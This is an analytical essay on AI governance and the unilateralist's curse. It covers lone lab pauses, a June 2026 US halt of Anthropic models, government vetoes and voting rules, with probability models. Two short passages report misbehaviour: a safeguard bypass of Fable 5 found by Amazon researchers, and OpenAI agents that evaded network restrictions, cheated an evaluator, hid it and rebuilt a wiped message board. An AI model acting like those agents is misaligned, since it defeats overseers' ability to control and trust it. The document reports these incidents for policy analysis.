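In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that Alexander attacked a weak version of the lone pause. Irving proposes a different version that avoids much of this dispute. In his version, a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller-scale capability research too. It moves the people who did that work to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a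 definition with everyone else, and invites others to help improve the definition over time. If others don't pause in response, the lab resumes training.

The two-lab example shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose a failed attempt reduces the lab's chance of getting there first from 50% to 40%. The chance of a good outcome then falls from 70% to 68%, while a successful attempt raises it to 90%. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is better than one in eleven, compared with one in three for a pause that never ends. More rivals make success harder, because a single lab that refuses can keep the race going. If four rivals all had to follow, each deciding independently, and the other figures stayed the same, each would need to have about a 55% chance of following for the attempt to be worthwhile.

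A lab that pauses alone also doesn't need permission to coordinate with others. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, but says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Constantin reports that Amodei has asked for a waiver from American antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have every developer stop related work whenever one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. This would be an example of the veto case, because the most alarming test result would determine whether everyone paused, though the pause would last only until the developers had put suitable precautions in place.

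Irving points out that conditional promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same problem when the lab must decide whether to resume. A rival might announce a pause and continue in secret, or stop pretraining while speeding up everything else. Anthropic's delay doesn't test the plan, because the restart depends on Anthropic's own progress on safety, not on whether anyone joins it.

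## When one government halts AI

A government that halts AI has a veto over the labs within its reach, because it can order them to stop even if they disagree. Labs elsewhere can carry on, so in relation to them the halt is a lone pause by one country. Whether the halt is mostly a veto or mostly a lone pause depends on how much of frontier AI development the government controls, either because the labs are on its territory or because they need something it can withhold.

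Of the seven frontier labs counted earlier, five are American and two are Chinese. If their errors are independent and no government intervenes, there is a 70.2% chance that at least one lab goes ahead with a harmful initiative (V = −1). An American halt leaves only the two Chinese labs and lowers that chance to 29.2%, while a Chinese halt leaves the five American labs and lowers it only to 57.8%. If the American government mistakenly halts a good initiative (V = +1), the world misses out only if both Chinese labs also misjudge it, which happens 2.5% of the time. The main effect of the mistake is therefore to leave the initiative to Chinese labs.

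Washington has more control over abilities that only the leading labs have than this count suggests. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, are about six or seven months behind the leading labs' models at hacking. An American halt on a new hacking ability would therefore work as a veto for roughly that long, then become a lone pause as others caught up.

Governments can also affect foreign labs by restricting their supplies. The Netherlands has none of the seven labs, but a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist, because officials enforce them by tracking goods. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that controls on open-weight models can still work,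 but only at the right chokepoints. This kind of halt is slow because a lab that can't buy new chips can still use its old ones.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that countries, like labs, can slow their own work but not one another's. Different groups hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it. Labs build and decide, outside evaluators can warn but cannot stop the work, and governments can regulate only within their borders. In June 2026 the American government showed the extent of its authority to stop AI.

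### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* describes the order as letting developers of the most capable models work voluntarily with agencies such as the National Security Agency and the Treasury for up to 30 days before a release. The order expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls.

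The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the models' release. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone worldwide.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the danger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible or why the order also covered every other country.

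Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, triggered the halt by reporting a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

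Later tests support Anthropic on the technical point, although Anthropic ran them itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 identified several software flaws for the Amazon researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same demonstration. These tests can't show whether Anthropic had turned down a reasonable request to fix the problem first.

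It is also unclear whom Lutnick consulted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials, but names no independent body that checked the claim before the order. Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that the decision was based on neither formal testing nor an agreed threshold. Lutnick's department has its own testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they have since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

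The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. He lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

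OpenAI was also affected. At the government's request, it introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

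The June order overrode Anthropic's judgement that Fable 5 was safe enough. It did very little to limit the ability that had caused the alarm, because people could still get the same help from GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reads the order's quick reversal as a sign that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available.

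Other countries can also take a halt as evidence of danger, just as rival labs can when one lab pauses. But those countries had reason to discount this halt. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. A foreign government couldn't easily tell whether Washington had discovered something about Fable 5 or was punishing a company it disliked.

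### Whether this is licensing

The Commerce Department's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown explains that the department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving its technology or source code, is not an export. Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's answers as a release of the model's technology. Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, but wanted Congress to replace it with proper standards and a defined process. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

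In *The Many Open Questions*, published in *Lawfare* in October, Conner (2026) argues that the government had created a "de facto AI model licensing system". In his article for the Center for American Progress, he reasons that no single step amounts to licensing, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can have it. The Foundation for American Innovation had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

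The text of the executive order, by contrast, ruled out mandatory licensing. A scholar at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) praised the order as better than proposals to turn frontier AI into a licensed industry. But *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights eight days before Lutnick's letter, pointed out that the order also laid the groundwork for mandatory licensing.

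Conner's description fits events better than the order's own wording. A government has a veto if a lab can't release a model over its objections, and after 12 June no American lab could count on being able to do so. Under a published licensing system, labs would at least know what requirements they had to meet. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and then declined to publish it. Conner lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents labs from sharing models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, an American advocacy group, is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

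### When several governments can each say no

Rosenbacke and colleagues use rocket launches as a model for who inside an AI lab should be able to stop a release. Before a launch, controllers ask every station in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. This works partly because the stations check different things and a rocket held today can usually fly later in the week. But if several governments judge the same question and each can veto indefinitely, the most pessimistic one decides. Five such governments making independent errors would block a good initiative more than half the time.

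The same thing can happen inside one government. In the ten weeks before its models returned, Anthropic dealt with the national cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. If each of them could hold up a release, the most worried one would decide. Their errors would overlap, though, because they would mostly be looking at the same tests.

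The effect of giving each government a veto depends on whether the veto applies to AI development or to a halt. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, can't take effect until all 44 states on a list have ratified it. Most of the world has done so, but the treaty is still not in force because the United States, China, India and several others on the list have not. Under the same rule, the listed government most optimistic about AI could block a treaty to halt it, allowing development to continue everywhere. If governments instead had a veto over AI development, the most fearful one could stop it everywhere. Negotiators can prevent a single government from blocking a halt by letting the treaty take effect once a set number of states have joined, but then only its members would have to pause.

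In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how governments could block AI development abroad without a treaty. They argue that if one state seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project by cyberattack or, in the extreme, by attacking data centres. Because every state would know this, the threat should deter them all from trying to build such an AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

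Every state capable of sabotage has, in effect, a veto over its rivals' most ambitious AI projects. These states would be protecting themselves and not the common good, so the unilateralist's curse applies only loosely, but the most alarmed state would still decide whether to attack. It would also be judging a secret foreign project from intelligence reports. Suppose three states could each sabotage a rival's project, and each had a 1% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival was about to pull far ahead. Over ten years, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be 26%. At 5% per year, it would be 79%.

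If a government halts its own labs and the decision turns out to be wrong, it can let them start again. It can't undo an attack on another country's data centre, and that country may retaliate. The case for tolerating a government that halts its own labs alone therefore doesn't extend to sabotage. Sabotage also doesn't work against weights that someone has already published.

### Which mistake is easier to undo

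A government can lift a mistaken halt, but it can't recall dangerous weights that it wrongly let a lab publish. This is a reason to tolerate a government that halts AI alone, even if it is probably mistaken, as long as the halt is short.

A simple calculation shows how short a lone halt must be to do more good than harm. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that releasing a model would cause a disaster with 100 units of harm, and that each month of needless delay causes 1 unit. Halting prevents 10 units of harm on average and, because there is a 90% chance that the delay is needless, causes 0.9 units per month. It is therefore worthwhile for up to about eleven months. If there is an even chance that a foreign lab would cause the same disaster anyway, the limit falls to between five and six months. Both limits assume that the government uses the time to find out whether the model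 is dangerous, since otherwise it will face the same choice when the halt ends.

This argument gives little support to the June order. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off at any time, so the government could have checked Amazon's report before issuing the order, although nobody could have undone an attack made in the meantime. The argument is strongest for open weights, where the government has done least. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models out of its framework, and quotes a policy adviser who said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

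The harms of delay also extend beyond the release itself. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign nationals might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government, and would in time make it hard for American labs to recruit abroad. Kahn quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who expected many Chinese-born researchers to go home. In *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), Stratfor thought the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI could give Chinese companies an advantage in developing and selling rival models. Nineteen days is too short to test these predictions, but they would matter a great deal in a year-long halt.

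How much harm a year of delay does is partly a moral question. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that AI could make people vastly richer and speed up cures for disease and ageing, so much of the harm from waiting would fall on people alive now. Bostrom had earlier argued that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett replies that this treats everyone now alive as replaceable. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about a halt.

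### Whether a halt would ever end

Barnett's main fear is that a temporary halt would become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will impose open-ended legal limits that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. In the calculation above, a planned three-month halt stops being worthwhile if the chance of it lasting ten years instead is more than about 7%. Barnett's figure covers every way such limits could arise, so it isn't the chance that one short halt will turn into a long one, but it suggests he would consider that chance too high.

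Scientists and governments soon lifted some past moratoriums, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Others became bans, such as those on human cloning. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a complete phase-out.

Barnett expects an AI pause to turn out like the German one. Like Decker, he doubts that anyone can prove an AI system safe, especially one that might hide its intentions. Waiting would also make resuming more frightening, because computing power would keep accumulating during the pause and AI abilities could jump almost overnight when it ended. Governments that foresaw this might keep extending the pause.

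One of his examples supports the opposite conclusion. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that turned into a ban, because a treaty followed in 1963. But the moratorium ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States did the same within weeks. The ban had to be negotiated afterwards.

Barnett argues that a long pause would be extremely hard to maintain. He thinks it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with an amount of computation that cost about $1 million in 2023. Any country that broke the pause could become enormously rich, and preventing countries from doing so for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state. He says this could mean either that an indefinite pause is infeasible or that it would be terrible.

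For a halt by one government, infeasibility is a more relevant worry than permanence. Other countries would keep improving their models, and companies, voters and generals at home would see what they were missing. Anthropic's customers and investors began complaining or suing in less than three weeks. A country can resist such pressure for a long time, as Germany did while France kept its nuclear reactors, but the rest of the world would still have the technology. A worldwide halt would leave no outsiders to show what everyone was giving up, so the fear of permanence is a much better argument against a global treaty than against a lone halt.

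Barnett also wrote in 2023 that the case for an AI catastrophe lacked firm evidence from real systems, and he was encouraged by GPT-4's grasp of ordinary morality. The evidence is now less reassuring. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026 OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Such incidents make a halt easier to justify, but they would also make it harder for a government to declare the danger over.

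Setting a halt's terms in advance would help. If a halt lapses after 90 days unless the legislature renews it, those who want to extend it have to make their case again. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving presidents a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. They would judge any authority to stop AI by whether it has a named person responsible, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. The June order had Lutnick's signature, a date and a stop that worked within hours, but no number that Anthropic or anyone else could have used to judge when it should end.

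## Ways of deferring to the group

The principle of conformity applies to an actor who wants to serve the common good in a group where any member can carry out or spoil an initiative, regardless of what the others want. Bostrom and colleagues say such an actor should reduce its likelihood of doing either alone "to a level that ex ante would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone has made an estimate. The test is therefore a policy's average results, so an actor can't exempt itself because it feels unusually sure this time.

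A policy lifts the curse if, when everyone follows it, it can be expected to remove the surplus or shortage of initiatives that comes from acting alone. It can still allow many mistakes. If groups following a policy carried out 15% of harmful initiatives and missed 15% of good ones, the policy would lift the curse because their errors would no longer be biased towards acting.

The principle applies to blocking as well as acting, so it isn't a general rule of caution. Under it, a lab should become less willing to publish its model weights when its peers are keeping theirs private, and a government should become less willing to refuse a treaty that needs every party's signature.

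### Comply in action, defy in thought

An actor can follow the principle by setting itself a higher bar for acting, or by changing its mind once it knows what the others think. It can also practice *group deference*, doing what the group judges best whatever it privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues call this moral deference and offer the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Under this approach, a lab that has heard the objections of four others and still thinks a release would do good should hold the model back, but it can keep its opinion and go on arguing for it.

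In the five-actor model, where an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, a single actor misjudges it 15.9% of the time and a majority of five does so 3.1% of the time. A well-meaning lab will therefore make the right choice more often if it follows the majority even when it disagrees, although sometimes the majority will be wrong and the lab right. In their working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of authority, that people should accept an authority if obeying it makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do.

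### Sharing data and reasons

The most obvious way for the actors to reduce disagreement is to share their evidence. In the model, they would then act on the average of their five estimates. When V is −1 or +1, that average has the wrong sign only 1.3% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 9.8%, because averaging can't remove shared errors.

To pool evidence, the actors need to know who the others are, have time to talk, and have evidence that is safe to share. If the dispute is about publishing a dangerous training method, explaining the method to everyone who might publish it partly releases it. And as Bostrom and colleagues admit, people often still disagree after a thorough briefing.

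Sceptics and people worried about AI have continued to disagree strongly about its risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction. The other eleven were experts worried about AI, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

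The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

The organisers also asked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would most change people's minds, usually with an answer due by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer to one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

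The groups were closer on the distant future. The sceptics put a 30% chance on at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40%. This is little help to a lab deciding what to release this year, because the groups still disagreed widely about timing. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping events, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

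Other studies found much the same. Abstracts on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, which lists the forecasting psychologist's work, describe an earlier tournament with four months of discussion. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither specialists nor generalist forecasters changed the other side's views much. A 2025 paper on two adversarial collaborations reports that neither group changed its long-term estimates. In September 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* still described such forecasts as varying "wildly". It contrasted Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades with experts' 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

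These results are probably close to a worst case for discussion. The 2023 organisers chose people because they disagreed, and asked them about an outcome that nobody can check for decades. Labs comparing tests of one model would have more evidence to discuss. Adversarial collaborations in science, where opponents can design a study together, seem to do somewhat better. Isch, Clark and Tetlock's *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed one. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

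Better evidence may help with AI too. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, and much less about morality. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. Labs that want to persuade one another should therefore share test results before theoretical arguments.

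Group members who disagree about long-term risks can't yet settle the matter by trusting whoever has the better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on those risks from less accurate forecasters. The answer depends on forecasting questions that resolve in 2030.

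A group that still disagrees could agree to act on its average estimate. That works only if everyone reports honestly. Suppose four labs estimate the value of a release at −1 and the fifth, which badly wants it, reports +6. The average is +0.4, so the release goes ahead. In a vote, the fifth lab would lose four to one however much it exaggerated.

### Letting one member decide

A group can avoid the curse without discussion by giving the decision to one member. In Bostrom and colleagues' deliberately silly example, only the tallest person able to carry out the initiative may act, and does so if and only if they think its value is positive. In the model, this cuts the chance of mistaken action at V = −1 from 57.8% to 15.9%, since only one estimate now counts. It also raises the chance of missing a good initiative to 15.9%. As written, the rule covers only acting, so a group whose members can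 each veto an initiative needs a matching rule that only the tallest may block it.

If a group of five lets its tallest member decide, everyone has to know who that is and accept the choice, but they needn't exchange evidence. However, the group ignores four of its five estimates and has no protection if the tallest member is biased or badly informed. People are also unlikely to agree to such a rule. A more natural version would give the decision to whoever developed the technology first. Several groups that had copied GPT-2 treated OpenAI roughly this way, until the Brown University release ended the arrangement. Among today's companies, this rule would also reward speed, because the first lab to develop a technology would decide for the rest.

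### Following law or custom

Bostrom and colleagues argue that actors should often defer to existing laws or customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everyone did. This rule is easier to adopt because people already support many of the institutions involved. The custom needn't be legally binding. For example, after two studies in 2001 and 2002 that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and seek outside advice about publishing them. An author who wanted to publish regardless would have had to find a journal outside the agreement.

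National law applies only within a country's borders. If the five American and two Chinese frontier labs each obeyed their own government, and each government made one independent estimate, the number of actors would fall from seven to two, and the chance that at least one goes ahead at V = −1 would fall from 70.2% to 29.2%. But the more permissive government would decide for both countries. An institution can also be biased or misinformed, and then everyone who defers to it makes the same mistake.

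For many AI decisions there is no suitable law or custom, so a group has to create a procedure. The most familiar one is a vote.

### Holding a majority vote

Under the voting rule, an actor should promote a majority vote among those able to carry out the initiative, accept the result if the vote takes place, and encourage others to do the same. If V = −1, a majority of five goes ahead only when at least three of them overestimate the value enough. Each does so with probability p = 0.159, so the chance is

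10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 3.1%

At V = +1, the chance of missing a good initiative is also 3.1%, by the same calculation. Requiring unanimity would give every member a veto, so the group would miss a good initiative 57.8% of the time. When initiatives worth +1 and −1 are equally common, perfect judgement would yield an average value of 0.50 per initiative. Pooling all the evidence yields 0.49, a majority vote 0.47, and letting the tallest member decide alone 0.34.

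A vote depends only on the middle estimate, so one wild overestimate does no damage. Voting can also dilute biases that differ from one voter to the next. Bostrom and colleagues cite research showing that the voters needn't all be good judges, as long as they are right more than half the time on average.

Majority voting is less effective at removing mistakes that members share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority carries out the harmful initiative 10.6% of the time, more than three times as often as with independent errors. This is still much better than letting naive actors decide separately, when at least one would go ahead 41.4% of the time, and better than letting the tallest member decide, who would go ahead 15.9% of the time. But if a shared bias is large enough, voting does worse than a single actor. Suppose every estimate is 1.5 too high on top of independent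 errors. A single actor would carry out the V = −1 initiative 69.1% of the time, and a majority of five would do so 82.5% of the time.

To hold a vote, the actors have to find one another, agree on the question and trust the count, and competing companies may need legal permission to decide together. The rule also applies only if a vote takes place, so actors need another rule for cases where nobody manages to hold one.

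The losers also have to abide by the result. If one of the five acts on its own estimate whenever it is outvoted, the chance of mistaken action at V = −1 rises from 3.1% to 17.0%. If two do so, it rises to 29.5%. A single lab that votes and then ignores the result can remove most of the benefit of voting.

### When to ask for more than a majority

A simple majority vote treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The economist Martin Weitzman thought this was wrong for solar geoengineering, the cooling scheme in the aerosol example. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman 2015) calls it a "free-driver" problem because almost any determined country with a medium-sized economy could afford to do it alone. Without coordination, the country that wants the most cooling sets the level for the world.

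In Weitzman's model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. Its people lose λ for every unit above that amount and 1 − λ for every unit below it, where λ (here a weight, not the search rate in Commey's model) is between 0 and 1. Now consider raising the level slightly. Everyone who wanted more gains 1 − λ, and everyone else loses λ. If a share s of the world's people wanted more, the increase does good overall when

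s × (1 − λ) > (1 − s) × λ

which simplifies to s > λ. So the share of votes needed to increase cooling should equal the weight on overdoing it. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is 3/4 and an increase should need three quarters of the votes. A simple majority is right only when λ is 1/2.

Weitzman proposed requiring a three-quarters majority of votes for geoengineering, but said the figure was somewhat arbitrary and a more cautious person might prefer four fifths. The rule deliberately makes cooling harder to increase than to reduce, since one quarter of the votes would be enough to reduce it. He called the proposal naive because countries have very rarely let an international vote bind them.

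The result doesn't carry over directly to the unilateralist's curse, because Weitzman's countries disagree only in how cooling affects them, and each is right about what it wants. Actors under the curse are all estimating the same value, and some are mistaken, so they need to know how strong a given vote count is as evidence that the initiative is good. The table gives the results for five actors under every possible rule.

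| Yes votes needed | Harmful step taken, independent errors | Good step missed, independent errors | Harmful step taken, errors correlated at 0.5 | Good step missed, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 41.4% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.28% | 21.1% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 0.28% | 18.1% | 4.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 1.5% | 41.4% |

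Suppose again that good and harmful initiatives are equally common. If errors are independent, two of the yes votes in a three-to-two result cancel the two no votes, and the remaining yes vote makes the initiative 5.3 times as likely to be good as harmful. Requiring a fourth yes vote is therefore worthwhile only if going ahead with a harmful initiative is more than 5.3 times as bad as missing a good one. At Weitzman's ratio of three to one, five independent actors should keep the simple majority.

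A group may need more than a simple majority when its members' errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, an initiative that wins a three-to-two vote is only about 1.8 times as likely to be good as harmful, because the three supporters may all be making the same mistake. If the possible harm is three times as large as the possible benefit, the group should then require four votes. Frontier labs' errors are correlated, so they have a stronger case than independent judges would for requiring a supermajority before a dangerous release.

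Irreversibility strengthens that case. Suppose five labs vote each year on whether to publish a model's weights, their errors are independent each time, and a decision to publish is final. Over three years, a simple majority rule would wrongly publish 9.0% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a four-vote rule. The four-vote rule would delay more good releases, but only 0.6% would still be blocked after three years. The benefit would be smaller if the labs repeated their errors from year to year. Weitzman's provision for a quarter of the voters to reverse a decision would not help once the weights had been published.

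### Predicting a vote nobody holds

When the actors can't communicate, each can still predict how a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an actor carry out the initiative if and only if it judges that a majority of those able to do so would favour it. If everyone predicts correctly, the results are the same as for a real vote, with 3.1% mistakes of each kind, and nobody has to organise one.

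The weak point of an imagined vote is that the actor may predict it wrongly. People tend to overestimate how much others agree with them, and the wrong guesses that can cause harm are those of actors who favour the initiative. Suppose V = −1 and opponents of the initiative always predict the vote correctly, but each supporter wrongly expects a majority half of the time when there isn't one. The chance that somebody acts is then 34.2%. If supporters always expect a majority, the chance is 57.8%, the same as without the imagined vote, though the person acting now feels supported.

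The forecasting tournament suggests that this is a danger in debates about AI. According to the Wharton School page, people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. Because they would think most people agreed with them, they would be more likely to wrongly block an AI project than to wrongly launch one. The tournament abstract doesn't report the same error among optimists, but an optimist who overestimated how many people agreed would release AI too readily.

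Bostrom and colleagues reply that even inaccurate predictions should help somewhat, if the most enthusiastic actors realise they are at the optimistic end. A lab could check by asking a few others before it acts, or by running an anonymous poll. If it can't do either, it should assume that its guess about the vote is biased towards its own opinion.

### Keeping private information alive

Deference can also deprive the group of the information it needs to decide well. A vote improves on one person's judgement because it combines several. If two of the five voters copy the first to speak, those three form a majority and the first speaker decides the outcome. The chance of mistaken action at V = −1 then rises from 3.1% back to 15.9%. If only one voter copies the first, the chance is 6.8%.

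"Defy in thought" therefore helps the group as well as accommodating stubborn people. An actor that adjusts its opinion to the group before voting counts the others' judgements twice and leaves out its own. Participants in the 2023 collaboration may have deferred to one another in this way. Both groups found it highly informative to ask whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which the Forecasting Research Institute took as a sign that people's social groups predict their beliefs well.

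Actors should write down their estimates before they hear anyone else's, then share evidence, and vote last. The Delphi method, which Saeri and colleagues used for their survey of AI risks, broadly follows this order. Experts give anonymous ratings and reasons, see what their peers wrote, and can revise their answers in later rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep people from giving way to the majority or to someone famous.

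A yes-or-no vote also doesn't show how strong each voter's evidence is. Suppose one lab has found a serious danger and estimates the value of a release at −3, while four others that haven't run the test estimate it at +0.2. The release wins four to one, although the average estimate is −0.44. The lab that found the danger would fail the group by quietly accepting this result. It should show the others its test and ask them to vote again.

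Deferring to the group is harder when the vote is imagined, because the others can't respond to evidence they have never seen. Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining how people would vote if they knew the secret. That is the right question, but the answer is more prone to wishful thinking, since most people expect anyone who saw their evidence to agree with them.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

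The best historical example of group deference comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what the resulting organisms might do. They had no established rule for deciding which experiments were safe. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop this research until they could discuss the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

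It held, which is impressive given how many people could have broken it. If 100 laboratories had each had an independent 5% chance of deciding that its own experiment was worth doing anyway, the chance of at least one going ahead would have been 99.4%. Many of the scientists presumably thought their own work was safe, but they complied while continuing to argue about the risks, in keeping with the slogan.

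The group at Asilomar decided by consensus, which could easily have given each member a veto. Since research had already stopped, a few determined pessimists might have kept it stopped. But the group was discussing the conditions under which research should proceed, so a scientist worried about one kind of experiment could ask for stricter precautions there without opposing all the others. Such bargaining can satisfy people who would have voted against a single proposal. A planned meeting also gave the moratorium a natural end, so each laboratory was giving up months of work rather than its whole field.

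The episode shows that people who are able to act alone, and have their own reasons to, can wait for a group decision even when no law requires it. It doesn't prove that acting alone would have caused a disaster, since the feared experiments might have been harmless. AI labs would give up more by waiting, because a few months can be their entire lead. They could still copy the form of the agreement by stopping one defined kind of work, setting a date to meet, and using the time to decide which precautions would let the work resume.

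## Who belongs to the group

Before an actor can defer to its group, somebody has to decide who is in it. Under the voting rule, the voters are the actors able to carry out the initiative. For publishing a frontier model's weights, that means the five to seven frontier labs, or only the two or three that have a model with the dangerous ability in question. Bostrom and colleagues defend this choice mildly, saying that such a group is often fairly easy to identify, and they raise several doubts about it without settling them. With AI, even identifying the group may be hard, because a lab may be using a model that outsiders don't know about.

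### People who never founded a lab

Some people can't carry out an initiative because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Bostrom and colleagues point out that excluding these people from the vote may skew it in the initiative's favour. In the extreme case, everyone who thinks the initiative is harmful has chosen not to acquire the means, so no opponent has a vote and the result is unanimously in favour, whatever the initiative's merits.

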